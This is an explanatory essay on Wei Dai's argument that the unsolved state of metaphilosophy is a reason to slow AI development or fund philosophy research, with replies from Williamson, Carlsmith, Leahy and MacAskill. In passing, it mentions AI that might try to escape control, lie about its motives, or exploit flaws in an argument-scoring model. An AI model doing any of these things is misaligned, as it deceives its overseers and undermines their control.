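# Unsolved metaphilosophy as a reason to slow AI development or to prioritize philosophy research

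## Metaphilosophy and the argument for delay

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress, and what makes its reasoning good or bad. A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI), above all the computer engineer Wei Dai, argue that the poor state of this subject has become a practical danger. AI developers are building systems that may shape the long-run future. Some of the decisions involved are philosophical, and nobody can tell good philosophical reasoning from bad as confidently as people can judge reasoning in mathematics or science. Some of these writers conclude that AI development should slow down, some that research on the nature of philosophy should come first, and some both.

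One example is the question of whether a digital mind can suffer. Suppose a company runs a program that writes about distress whenever its operators interrupt it. Engineers can inspect every number inside the program, and psychologists can compare its behavior with that of people in pain, but their findings do not settle the question because people disagree about which facts about a system would amount to suffering. Two experts can accept all the same measurements and still reach opposite conclusions, and there is no test that both would accept as showing which of them is wrong.

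The company has to act on some answer to whether the program can suffer, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. If it runs a million copies, alters them at will and deletes them, it acts as if they cannot suffer or their suffering matters little. If it shields them, it pays for a precaution that may protect nobody. Someone who works on metaphilosophy asks what would make an answer a good one, including whether intuitions about such unfamiliar cases count as evidence and when a clever argument that nobody can refute should change what the company does.

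Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI's aims and behavior match what its developers or users intend. A corrigible AI is one that accepts correction and helps its overseers keep control of it. Neither property determines what the overseers should intend. If the company is wrong about digital suffering, a perfectly aligned AI will efficiently help it act on that mistake. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would make the mistake more serious because it could apply one view across a whole civilization. The mistake may also persist after people change their minds if it leads to lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer reverse a choice about values or institutions.

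### How the argument developed

Forethought, a research organization that interviewed Dai in June 2026, introduces him as an engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems. He was writing about philosophy and AI long before the subject became fashionable. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a 2010 post on the online forum LessWrong, he discussed how people might create "Friendly AI", then the usual term for AI that is safe and good for humanity. He thought they would have to either solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy, or solve metaphilosophy and learn how to program a machine to do philosophy. He was not optimistic that they could do either in the few decades he thought they had, but metaphilosophy looked slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had tried it.

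Most of that post is about why humans can do philosophy at all. Dai's example was probability and decision theory. People began with no concept of probability, developed a mathematical account of rational belief and choice, and then started to find faults in it. There is no evident reason why evolution would have given foragers this ability, and high intelligence does not seem to guarantee it. Dai described an agent that starts with a fixed probability for every hypothesis a computer can express, revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Such an agent could be highly intelligent, but it could never realize that its starting probabilities were mistaken. Dai did not know how to choose among three explanations: that this agent is a rare exception and almost all possible minds have philosophical ability, that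 humans gained the ability as a side effect of evolving something else, or that humans were lucky. This matters for AI because developers can expect philosophical ability to emerge without deliberate effort only if it is common among possible minds.

Dai gave the argument its lasting form in two posts published on February 10, 2019. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) named it and listed ways the arrival of AI might still go well. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) covers the stakes and the nature of the difficulty. Dai argues there that a powerful AI, or a joint civilization of humans and AIs, would probably waste value on an astronomical scale if wrong philosophical ideas guided it. In the discussion below the post, he explained that solving metaphilosophy means understanding what people do, or should do, when they do philosophy, at least as well as anyone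 now understands doing mathematics or science.

Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported that he was making little progress alone and asked why virtually nobody else was interested in the philosophical competence of AI, meaning its ability to reach correct or well-justified answers and not merely to argue persuasively. He described the positions of four unnamed people he knew. One expected the first general-purpose AI to gain a long lead and, if aligned, to make digital copies of human minds and refer philosophical questions to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent but was too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject in mind while doing other safety work, and the fourth thought it important and neglected but felt better suited to alignment research. This did not reassure Dai, who told one reader that, speaking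 selfishly, he feared extinction a little less than surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence that was aligned "in some narrow technical sense".

By 2025, delay had become central to Dai's argument. That October he responded to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), in which the philosopher William MacAskill urged people who want to do the most good to take up neglected problems such as AI rights and the use of AI to seize power. Dai replied that at least one such problem would probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps one of several decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging by the record of comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thought that solving metaphilosophy could take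 decades at the least. Later in the 2025 exchanges he called philosophical difficulty an additional reason to pause or stop AI. This reason would still apply if developers solved every technical problem of control.

Dai made the argument again in April 2026, during the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Forethought's essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives (announced in Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). He argued that a pause now would allow time to work on metaphilosophy and on the philosophical competence of AI before AI reaches human level. He expected training to speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people more than philosophy, so a later pause would begin with the wrong kind of AI.

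In July, Dai (2026) went further in *The Long (Self-)Correction* and criticized the idea of a pause itself, asking "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The usual answer is that the time would be used to make AI safer. Dai answered that humans themselves are not yet safe as builders or overseers of powerful AI, or as the models for its values, and that correcting their flaws will take a long process that may not succeed.

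### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai's 2019 list contains five proposals for getting the philosophy right. Dai does not prove that the list is complete, and one reader of an earlier version objected to any claim outside mathematics that something can happen in only a limited number of ways. Dai gives his reasons for doubting each proposal across his writings from 2010 to 2026.

Philosophy is too slow for the most direct plan, which is to solve the important philosophical problems before advanced AI arrives and build the answers into it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai observed that a person who spends a lifetime on one such problem has little chance of reaching an answer that deserves high confidence, and that humanity has worked on some of them for hundreds or thousands of years without a final solution.

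Developers could instead solve metaphilosophy and program the result into an AI, which would then work through the individual problems itself. Dai saw a precedent in science, where people learned about nature faster after using philosophy to develop a scientific method than they had by philosophizing about nature directly. He saw a similar precedent in what logic did for mathematics. But nobody knows how hard the corresponding step is for philosophy, and Dai says almost nobody is attempting it.

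A third proposal is to have AI learn philosophy from humans, as it has learned much else, without anyone first understanding how philosophy works. But examples of people coming up with truly new ideas are scarce, and published arguments don't show the changes of mind that lead from one idea to the next, so a learning system has little to copy. Developers would also have no good way to check what the system learned. They could compare its answers with human answers on familiar questions, but, as Dai told a reader who suggested something similar, it might fail on entire classes of problems that nobody tests because nobody has thought of them yet.

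Another proposal, the long reflection, is that people first make themselves safe from immediate danger and then take as long as they need to work out their values before doing anything irreversible. Dai later criticized this for treating a shortage of time as the main human defect. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists flaws that include being bad at philosophy, failing to notice it, and falling for plausible arguments and flattery. People with these flaws could get permanently stuck in a wrong view, or end the reflection early because they had all become confident too soon. Toby Ord, the philosopher whose book *The Precipice* set out the long reflection, replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing.

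The remaining route is to leave the questions open and rely on corrigible AI. Some users will care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would protect and assist them for as long as the thinking takes. This works only if enough users care and can think well, and Dai doubts that most people have either the raw capacity or a sound enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He also doubts how much the AIs could help. Arguments invite counterarguments, which invite more in turn, so the tree of possible arguments grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. AIs could fill in far more of the tree than human philosophers can, but they may have poor judgment about which branches deserve attention, and the resulting literature may be too large for any human to read in time. Many users would then let the AI decide. Dai concludes that going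 through the arrival of advanced AI without either a solution to metaphilosophy or AI that can reliably do philosophy by itself is "enormously risky, even if we have corrigible AIs helping us."

### The premises and the two conclusions

Dai does not set out his case in numbered steps. Put together from these writings, it rests on five premises.

1. A good long-term future depends on correct answers to hard philosophical questions.
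2. Humans are not at present reliable enough to answer those questions.
3. AI is not reliable enough to answer them either, and greater capability in other fields will not by itself make it so.
4. The arrival of advanced AI will make some errors permanent.
5. More time, or more research, would lead to better answers.

The first three premises together imply only that someone will probably get important things wrong, which has been true throughout history. Premise 4 adds a deadline. A society that misjudged the suffering of animals could change its laws a century later, but it might have no such chance if it had already handed its laws to a superintelligence with fixed aims. Premise 5 turns this worry into a reason to act, and its "or" joins two different claims.

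The conclusion that AI development should slow down depends on all five premises, with premise 5 read as a claim about time. If humans could already answer the questions, they could write the answers down and proceed. If AI could answer them, faster development would bring the answers sooner. If later generations could repair every error, waiting would gain little, and if extra years brought no better answers, it would gain nothing. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are not among the premises. Some group of governments or companies must be able to slow development, and the benefit must outweigh the lives and wealth lost through delay and the other risks it creates.

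"Put philosophy first" has two meanings. It can mean that nobody should build superintelligence until the philosophy is done, which is a demanding version of the call to slow down. It can also mean that philosophy should get money and talent ahead of other work, which is a separate recommendation. This second recommendation needs the first two premises, along with premise 5 read as the claim that additional people working on these questions would make a difference before it is too late. It needs only a weaker form of premise 3, that AI will not become good at philosophy without deliberate effort, because research now might be what makes AI competent later. Without the urgency that premise 4 supplies, philosophy would still be worth funding but would have no special claim to come before other work. The recommendation does not require that a slowdown be possible, but it does require that a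 researcher or a dollar do more good here than in, for example, alignment.

So either conclusion could hold without the other. If philosophy improves only as whole cultures argue, experiment and change over centuries, extra time would be valuable and a research program nearly useless. Dai leaned this way in 2026, hoping to preserve the conditions in which humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over very long periods. If instead a small team could make a breakthrough in a few years, funding it would be urgent, and the need for philosophical progress would hardly justify a pause of decades.

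The difficulty of the questions has also been given as a reason both to work on something else and to slow AI down. In the discussions of 2025, a philosopher who had moved into AI safety told Dai that he had considered working on these problems but chose other work, partly because they are so intractable. He said that a serious attempt at one takes at least a book, and that the author will probably neither feel confident of the answer nor persuade other philosophers. Another participant replied that problems this hard are a reason to slow AI down, because otherwise nobody will solve them in time. The philosopher agreed that this would follow if solving them before transformative AI arrives greatly improved the future, but he expected smart, corrigible AIs to help with them afterwards.

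## What it would mean to solve metaphilosophy

Two of Dai's five routes depend on understanding how philosophical reasoning works. Developers would need that understanding to program the reasoning into an AI, or to check an AI that had learned philosophy by example. To explain philosophical reasoning, they would first have to say roughly what it is, and philosophers disagree about that. Dai gives several overlapping descriptions but no single definition.

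### Questions without a method

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them or they have no established method for answering it. One reader of the post contrasted this with mathematics, where people agree on a small set of permitted steps, so anyone can check a proof one step at a time. Philosophers have no such set, and a new argument may later refute any step in their reasoning. Once people have a trusted way to check answers to a question, it moves out of philosophy and into mathematics or one of the sciences.

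If that is right, philosophy's record looks poor partly because questions stop being counted as philosophy once they are solved. That does not make the remaining questions any easier. For example, there is still no method for determining whether a program can suffer.

Dai also describes philosophy as a way of handling cases unlike past experience. Engineers train a machine-learning system on some range of examples, and a distributional shift occurs when the system meets cases outside that range. Dai thought that such systems then extrapolate more or less at random, whereas humans sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused. One of his examples is whether people owe moral concern to insects or to learning algorithms. A commenter thought that a simple calculation could reproduce this confusion. If an agent has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times, it is nearly certain that the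 coin always will. A single tail spreads its belief over more possibilities, so it should explore before betting again. This may explain the feeling of confusion, but it doesn't explain how people come up with possibilities they had not already considered. In 2010, Dai was puzzled by a similar question about the invention of probability theory.

Philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, and Dai sees no reason to think it isn't. Because it is so slow, he would use it mainly to find faster methods. He adds decision theory to his precedents from science and mathematics. A critic replied that philosophers are good at posing questions, and at separating out pieces small enough for some science to work on, but bad at finding answers. Another reader thought that philosophers propose plausible answers all the time and fail only to convince one another. The disagreement matters to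 a company deciding how to treat a program that may suffer, because if the critic is right, even excellent philosophy would only help the company ask a better question.

From the outside, philosophy looks like a debate with no fixed end. Dai contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof settles a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing flaws. He likens mathematics to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, even if they were hard to find. In philosophy, perhaps no number of rounds is enough to settle every question.

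### A machine that can change its answer

Dai's most exact comparison comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and on the usual definition it has answered a question once it prints an answer and stops. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a General Turing Machine, which can edit what it has printed and need never stop. It still counts as producing a result if it changes each symbol only finitely many times. Formally, where T(p, t) is the machine's output after t steps of a program p, the output converges on a result x if, for every n, the first n symbols of T(p, t) match the first n symbols of x from some time onward. There need not be any way to calculate that time.

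Schmidhuber illustrates the idea with the question of whether another program, Q, ever stops. The machine immediately prints "does not halt" and then runs Q. If Q stops, the machine changes its answer to "halts". It makes at most one correction, and its final answer is always right.

Now suppose that Q has been running for a billion steps and the answer is still "does not halt". Q may run forever, in which case the answer is already correct, or it may halt at the next step, and the output so far is the same either way. There can be no general rule for how long to wait. If we could calculate, for every program, a number of steps after which no correction would come, we could find out whether any program halts by waiting that long. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

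Philosophy seemed to Dai a lot like this. People keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive, and even if they reach the truth, they never really know when they have. A reader of the post gave the example of knowledge, which philosophers had long been content to define as justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone's justified belief is true only by luck, as when a person reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and most philosophers gave up the definition.

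Philosophy may in some ways be worse off than the machine in the example. Once that machine outputs "halts", an observer knows the answer is final, whereas philosophers can overturn an answer and later restore it. That machine also has to settle eventually, but some General Turing Machines switch between two answers forever. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine, for every program, whether the program's output will settle, even if the machine may revise its verdict a finite number of times. Suppose a machine U could do it. Someone could then write a program that runs U on the program's own code, keeps changing its output while U's current verdict is "settles", and leaves its output alone while the verdict is "never settles". U would be wrong if its final verdict were "settles", because the program would change its output forever, and wrong if its final verdict were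 "never settles", because the program would stop changing it.

This theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, so someone might still show that one particular process settles. But the comparison with a General Turing Machine does not show that human philosophy is such a process, and Dai's practical advice depends on assuming that it is. He asked what people should do if they had such a machine and no other way to solve a set of very important problems. They would try to work out its design and build copies, which corresponds to solving metaphilosophy. If they couldn't, they would put many layers of protection around it. Dai thought that protecting philosophy in this way meant either stopping technological progress, through global coordination or one group's decisive advantage, or building AIs that take their ultimate goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.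 Slowing AI is a fallback for people who do not understand philosophy well enough to reproduce it. Someone who expects human debate to go in circles forever has much less reason to protect it.

### Why copying may fail

Training a machine-learning system to imitate the machine's visible behavior would be easier than working out its design. To explain his doubts about this approach, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, they evaluate the ones already proposed, and as they do so they update a hidden state that changes how they will propose and evaluate in future. For example, a philosopher who reads Gettier's cases may reject one definition of knowledge and also become more suspicious of definitions in general, but the second change may not be recorded in anything published.

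Evaluation looks like the easiest activity to learn, since people can collect many human judgments of arguments. Developers might therefore train a system to score arguments and then have a computer search for the ones with the highest scores. Dai thinks this has some chance of working. A powerful search could find arguments that score well only because of mistakes in the scoring, so the plan would need safeguards. A more serious problem is that the plan leaves out proposing and updating. A system trained on what philosophers accepted in 1950 would probably give a high score to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and it would have no process for changing its standards when a better objection appeared. Dai thinks proposing and updating are very hard or impossible for machine learning to capture, since the written record shows so little of either.

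Missing records cannot be the whole obstacle, though, because mathematicians' papers also leave out how they arrived at their ideas. In mathematics, an AI can make up for this by trying many approaches and checking which ones work, so it doesn't need to imitate the mathematician's unrecorded thinking. Imitation matters more in philosophy because philosophy has no such check.

### Philosophy as one more science

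All of this assumes that philosophy is unusual. Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks it is much less unusual than most people believe, including most philosophers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes his view and applies it to AI. In his view, philosophy is a science, though like mathematics it is not a natural science. It differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He thinks philosophers study the world and not just words, so a philosopher who works on knowledge is interested in knowledge itself, as an ornithologist is interested in birds. They make progress through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. When someone claims that philosophy differs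 from science in some way, Williamson usually replies that the claim misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes science, or identifies only a minor difference.

If the methods overlap this much, an AI that can do scientific research should be able to do philosophical research too. If progress comes in small steps, many copies of the AI could work on parts of a problem at once. Premise 3, that greater capability in other fields will not make AI reliable at philosophy, would then be false, and faster AI development might bring the answers sooner. The post makes these points but still concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

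Dai replied by asking why people understand the nature of science and mathematics so much better than that of philosophy. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction gives one of science. Solomonoff induction works like the idealized agent in Dai's 2010 post and gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability. Dai considers both accounts very far from perfect but says philosophy has nothing even remotely like them.

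A defender of Williamson could answer that no working scientist uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly, and that science advanced for centuries without it. The lack of a formal account may therefore show little about whether a field can advance. Other participants pointed out that philosophers easily get stuck in wrong answers, which is more relevant to AI. Contradictions are harder to spot in philosophy than in mathematics, and observation can't correct a mistake when nobody can test the cases under discussion. This would be a problem even if Williamson were right about method, because experiments are also hardest to do in the parts of physics that most resemble philosophy, so an AI might struggle with those parts as well as with philosophy.

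### Philosophy as a human practice

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees with Dai that people use philosophy to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He describes a common procedure in which philosophers revise their judgments about particular cases or their general principles until the two fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. But he doubts that there is always a correct way to extend a concept. For example, different value systems give different verdicts on whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and even a single value system might give several, depending on how people refine it. People may still want their values refined in a certain way because that way is theirs, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

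For this reason Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI may be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics. He allows that some philosophical questions may have objective answers. Ethics is his clearest example of a field that may lack them, but he suspects the same is true elsewhere, such as when people must decide whether to keep using an old concept after science has changed their picture of the world.

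Carlsmith's view would change Dai's argument a good deal. He expects advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, because a superintelligence would know how humans would reason on reflection. He worries mainly about whether it would be disposed to reason that way, which makes the problem a branch of alignment. He also denies that anyone needs to "meta-solve" the great philosophical questions now, meaning to be confident of the procedure that would answer them. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, and that this has always been their situation. He makes exceptions for a few concepts, such as manipulation, that an advanced AI would have to apply correctly in cases too complicated for humans to follow.

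But giving up on objective answers also removes a source of safety. If all intelligent beings tended toward the same philosophy, even an AI with a very strange design might arrive at it. If good philosophy is a product of human history, an AI will have it only if people manage to pass it on. Carlsmith accepts that this could make good philosophy harder to elicit from an AI than other kinds of reasoning.

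In the discussion of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replied in January 2026 that humans disagree so much that many of their philosophies, and many of their ways of doing philosophy, must be wrong. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, have AI reproduce the whole range of human traditions, or find some compromise, and he found none of these acceptable. Carlsmith had compared the question of whose philosophy to use with the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and had taken no strong stand on either. The comparison seems fair, but treating the question as part of alignment does not make it easier. Another commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, citing ethicists who reject the method. If people cannot agree even on how to describe good human reasoning,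 that gives some support to Dai's claim that nobody yet understands what philosophers are doing.

### If there is no right way

In the 2023 discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy thought it plausible that people who use the word "metaphilosophy" are not referring to anything coherent, and that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Humans might be making things up based on their starting assumptions and surroundings. He still thought some ways of doing philosophy could be better than others, and compared them to the algorithms that engineers use to train neural networks. Some algorithms work better than others on the problems people care about, but none is best for every problem.

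On this view, much of the case for delay seems to disappear. There is no correct method for people to miss, and premise 1, which says that a good future depends on correct answers, needs rewriting. Another participant replied that the work would then become more important, because humans could not leave it to AI if there were no correct method for even a very intelligent AI to discover. People would have to decide which approaches they endorse before delegating to agents smarter than themselves, and the participant saw no sign that mainstream alignment research was addressing this. Leahy answered that this was "not an unreasonable position". He thought the best way to make such a decision was to improve global coordination, which required using regulation to gain time.

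The reply replaces a search for the truth with a choice, which weakens the case for a very long delay. The search may need decades and a breakthrough, whereas people can choose by negotiation or by vote. They might also delegate to an AI provisionally and change their minds later, provided that the AI actually accepts correction. They would risk committing themselves to a way of reasoning that they would have rejected after more thought. The loss, judged by their own standards, could be enormous, but they could guard against it by keeping the choice open.

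### Whether anyone could recognize a solution

Dai thinks there is something to find. In the 2023 discussion he said he wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, just as decision theory describes how people should choose rather than how they do. He also wants the theory to be convincing enough that many people will trust an AI's philosophical reasoning because they believe the theory behind it. But whether a theory is convincing is a separate question from whether it is correct. Anyone can observe whether it has convinced people, but judging whether it should convince them takes some philosophy, which the theory was supposed to put on a firm footing.

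This circle is familiar to academic philosophers. Williamson (2024), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, asks how a philosopher's metaphilosophy relates to the rest of their philosophy. One participant in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested treating the circle as programmers treat a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, when they use an early version to build a better one. People could similarly use their present ideas about good reasoning to improve their philosophy, then use the improved philosophy to revise those ideas. Dai was willing to take whatever he could get in place of ultimate foundations. But programmers can test a new compiler on programs whose correct results they already know, while the only comparable tests in philosophy are judgments that the improved theory might overturn.

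Another commenter, writing under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, described what a solution might look like. A technically skilled community of philosophers makes great progress on many individual problems. They notice that a few procedures produced many of the solutions, for example by translating a problem into a standard form and solving that. They also find reasons to believe that the same procedures will work on new problems. Those procedures would be the solution to metaphilosophy, and people could test them, at least in part, on problems that weren't used to find them.

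On that account, people have to solve the individual problems before they can solve metaphilosophy, so metaphilosophy is not a shortcut. The commenter noted that automating a task is often harder than doing it, since people could walk long before they could program a robot to walk. Dai answered that humans can already do philosophy, only very slowly, and that understanding a whole class of problems may be easier than understanding one problem in it. For example, a programmer who gives an AI a good decision theory may enable it to solve a complicated decision problem that the programmer hardly understands.

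A different commenter proposed agreement as the sign of success. Researchers would build a series of better and better models of philosophy and compare them with one another and with human reasoning the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take an action that most of the models rated as good. Two models would count as agreeing if each rated the other's answer as acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed. Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than either understanding philosophy or letting a well-chosen group of people think without time pressure, because all the models might share a blind spot.

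The General Turing Machine illustrates the risk. A thousand copies of the program that checks whether Q halts will all print "does not halt" until they all turn out to be wrong. Agreement is better evidence when the models could easily have disagreed. In a 2026 interview by Forethought, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed training AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of principles about how to reason, and looking for convergence. Agreement among those AIs would be stronger evidence than agreement among successive versions of one model, although they might still share errors from similar training data. And if Carlsmith is right that some questions have no objective answer, a failure to converge would not show that any of the AIs had made a mistake. Mutual acceptance therefore seems more useful as a safety check on a reversible step than as proof that anyone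 has solved metaphilosophy.

Leahy objected that metaphilosophy is too "hopelessly broad" to guide anyone's work, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem eventually arrives at it. He feared that it would occupy clever young people forever without producing anything tangible, and he expected to clear up more of his own confusion by building a company, where he would find out when he was wrong. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. Leahy answered that feedback from the world had helped him with everything from practical decisions to his own values. Such experience may well improve a person's judgment, but it is hard to see how running a company could answer a philosophical question such as whether a program suffers.

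Leahy's complaint is fair against the broadest version of the goal, which is to describe everything people do when they solve problems they have no method for. Dai has also described smaller tasks, such as finding out whether philosophical problems share anything besides the lack of a method, or finding explicit methods for some of them. Researchers can work on these tasks directly, and a familiar sign of success would be a question moving from philosophy to another field.

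Some people have also tried to define philosophical reasoning as a whole. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, published in October 2024, treats it as a search for valid ways of breaking a poorly understood subject into parts. It also concludes that AI at or above human level would be philosophical and wise. Accepting this account would mean giving up premise 3, so a successful theory of philosophy might end the argument for delay. But there is no agreed test for whether to accept the account.

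Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before AI with general human abilities arrived. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he said the work had a small chance of a high return. He also thought someone had to try, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he did not know how to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as large as stopping technological progress, though he did not expect the evidence to be very persuasive.

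## Which philosophical mistakes could become permanent

Few people would stop technological progress to prevent a minor mistake, or one that anyone could correct a year later. The case for delay therefore depends on there being philosophical questions where a wrong answer would waste a great deal of value (premise 1) and later generations could not repair the damage (premise 4). For many questions, the potential waste looks serious but the damage looks much less permanent.

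### What survival alone would secure

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two factors. The first is the chance that humanity survives this century, meaning that it avoids extinction, a takeover by misaligned AI, and any other catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value. The second is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a fraction of the best feasible future, which is roughly what people would achieve if things went exceptionally well. His illustrative figures, which he describes as close to his own views, are 80% for survival and 10% for quality, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one.

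Removing every risk to survival, with nothing else changed, would raise the future's expected value from 8% to 10% of the best possible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risks alone but making every surviving future as good as it could be would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

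If S is the chance of survival and F is the quality of the future given survival, then raising quality to its maximum gains S(1 − F) and making survival certain gains F(1 − S). Quality has more room for improvement whenever F is lower than S. With survival at 80% and F at 90%, the first gain is less than half the second, so survival is the bigger problem.

The ratio depends heavily on F, which nobody can measure. With survival at 80%, the ratio is 396 if F is 1% and 36 if F is 10%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, reports that MacAskill put F below 1% in his book *What We Owe The Future*, moved close to 10% after hearing some new arguments, and settled between 5% and 10% after studying them. Dai calls his expectation "similarly pessimistic" but is reluctant to give a number because he is very unsure how to quantify it.

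Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much of the loss comes from bad philosophy. People might know what would make the future better but prefer to spend their resources on themselves, or their institutions might fail to carry out what they want. The 72 points are therefore the most that better philosophy could gain. MacAskill also thinks that improving the quality of the future is probably less tractable than improving the odds of survival, and he regards this as the strongest argument against his view.

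The percentages are harder to accept once they are defined precisely. A future is worth 10% of the best future if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who accepts MacAskill's figure should therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to certainly getting a future of the quality he expects. Anyone who would refuse that gamble should put F higher, which leaves less at stake in premise 1.

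### How one mistake could cost so much

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, bargaining has replaced war, and the natural world has recovered. They think even this future could fall far short of what was possible, because its inhabitants might have made one serious moral mistake without noticing.

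Their simplest model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A society that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth would get only 10% of the possible value, whereas it would get 82% if value were the average of the factors. If there are N independent factors and every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected value of the future is 1/2 to the power N, which is about 3% for five factors. The model assumes that one low score removes most of the future's value, which is the point in dispute.

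Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more generally that, on most plausible moral views, a future could easily fall far short of the best possible. On some views, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, so a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. On other views, there is a limit to how good things can get. The Milky Way may then be enough, but most versions of these views are so sensitive to suffering that a tiny amount across a huge civilization would cancel most of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow class of views that avoid both problems, and they judge those views implausible for other reasons. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could also treat it as evidence that moral theories become unreliable at this scale.

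Dai had already argued in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that people might be able to affect far more than astronomical waste, the value lost when the stars and galaxies within reach go unused. If every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, then universes with much more computing power than ours probably contain simulations of ours. A superintelligence descended from humanity could use some of its resources to look for those universes and work out how to influence them, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs the simulation or by appealing to the altruism of its operators.

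The reasoning would take many steps, and Dai saw no way to check them by experiment. A civilization might never think of the possibility, or might miscalculate its expected value. It might not know how to value the strange beings it found, or might choose the wrong way to reach them. A mistake at any step could lose more value than the entire visible universe contains.

This resembles Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment, and paying seems to maximize expected value however unlikely the promise is. Dai was not sure whether the same objection applied to his argument. But he was proposing only that civilization get into a position to find out what to do, not that anyone act on the idea yet. That makes the argument easier to accept but also less urgent, because people who have never considered larger universes can begin a million years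 from now, provided they still have resources and can change their minds.

### Errors that later people could correct

Carlsmith replies to arguments about the stakes of philosophy by pointing out that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and society keeps functioning. His examples include mistakes about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a remark was dishonest, and whether a fetus is a person. Such mistakes can be very harmful, and he expects AIs to make more of them and to lead people into others. But he counts a mistake as existential only if it puts civilization on a wrong path more or less permanently.

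He has several reasons for thinking that few errors do. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. An AI that is not trying to escape control can often ask people about hard questions. Its concepts also don't have to hold up in every extreme case, since an AI that checks its conduct against an ordinary idea of honesty will meet fewer bizarre cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. And a borderline case often matters less because it is borderline. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern on a computer grid counts as alive, because the pattern lacks most of what makes ordinary living things valuable.

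Carlsmith accepts that a good future probably requires getting consciousness, moral status and decision theory right, but he doesn't think this has to happen before advanced AI arrives, as long as people take the next few steps well. He thinks some discussions of alignment have set the wrong standard by treating it as a way to guarantee the whole future in advance.

The point about borderline cases is weak when applied to digital minds. A program that can suffer would be an unfamiliar kind of mind, but its suffering might be as bad as anyone's, and there could be far more such programs than people. The rest of the reply is persuasive, and it raises the standard that premise 4 has to meet. A question must be important, and there must also be some point after which people can no longer act on a better answer. The usual candidates differ widely in this second respect.

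| Question | What a wrong answer could cost | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status of digital minds | Mistreatment of most minds that ever exist, or the loss of human control for no good reason | Rights that nobody can withdraw, or minds designed never to complain |
| Population ethics | Most of the possible value, through too few lives or lives of the wrong kind | Creating a population, which is much harder to undo than waiting |
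| Decision theory | Heavy losses in conflicts and negotiations | Binding commitments, or threats that someone carries out |
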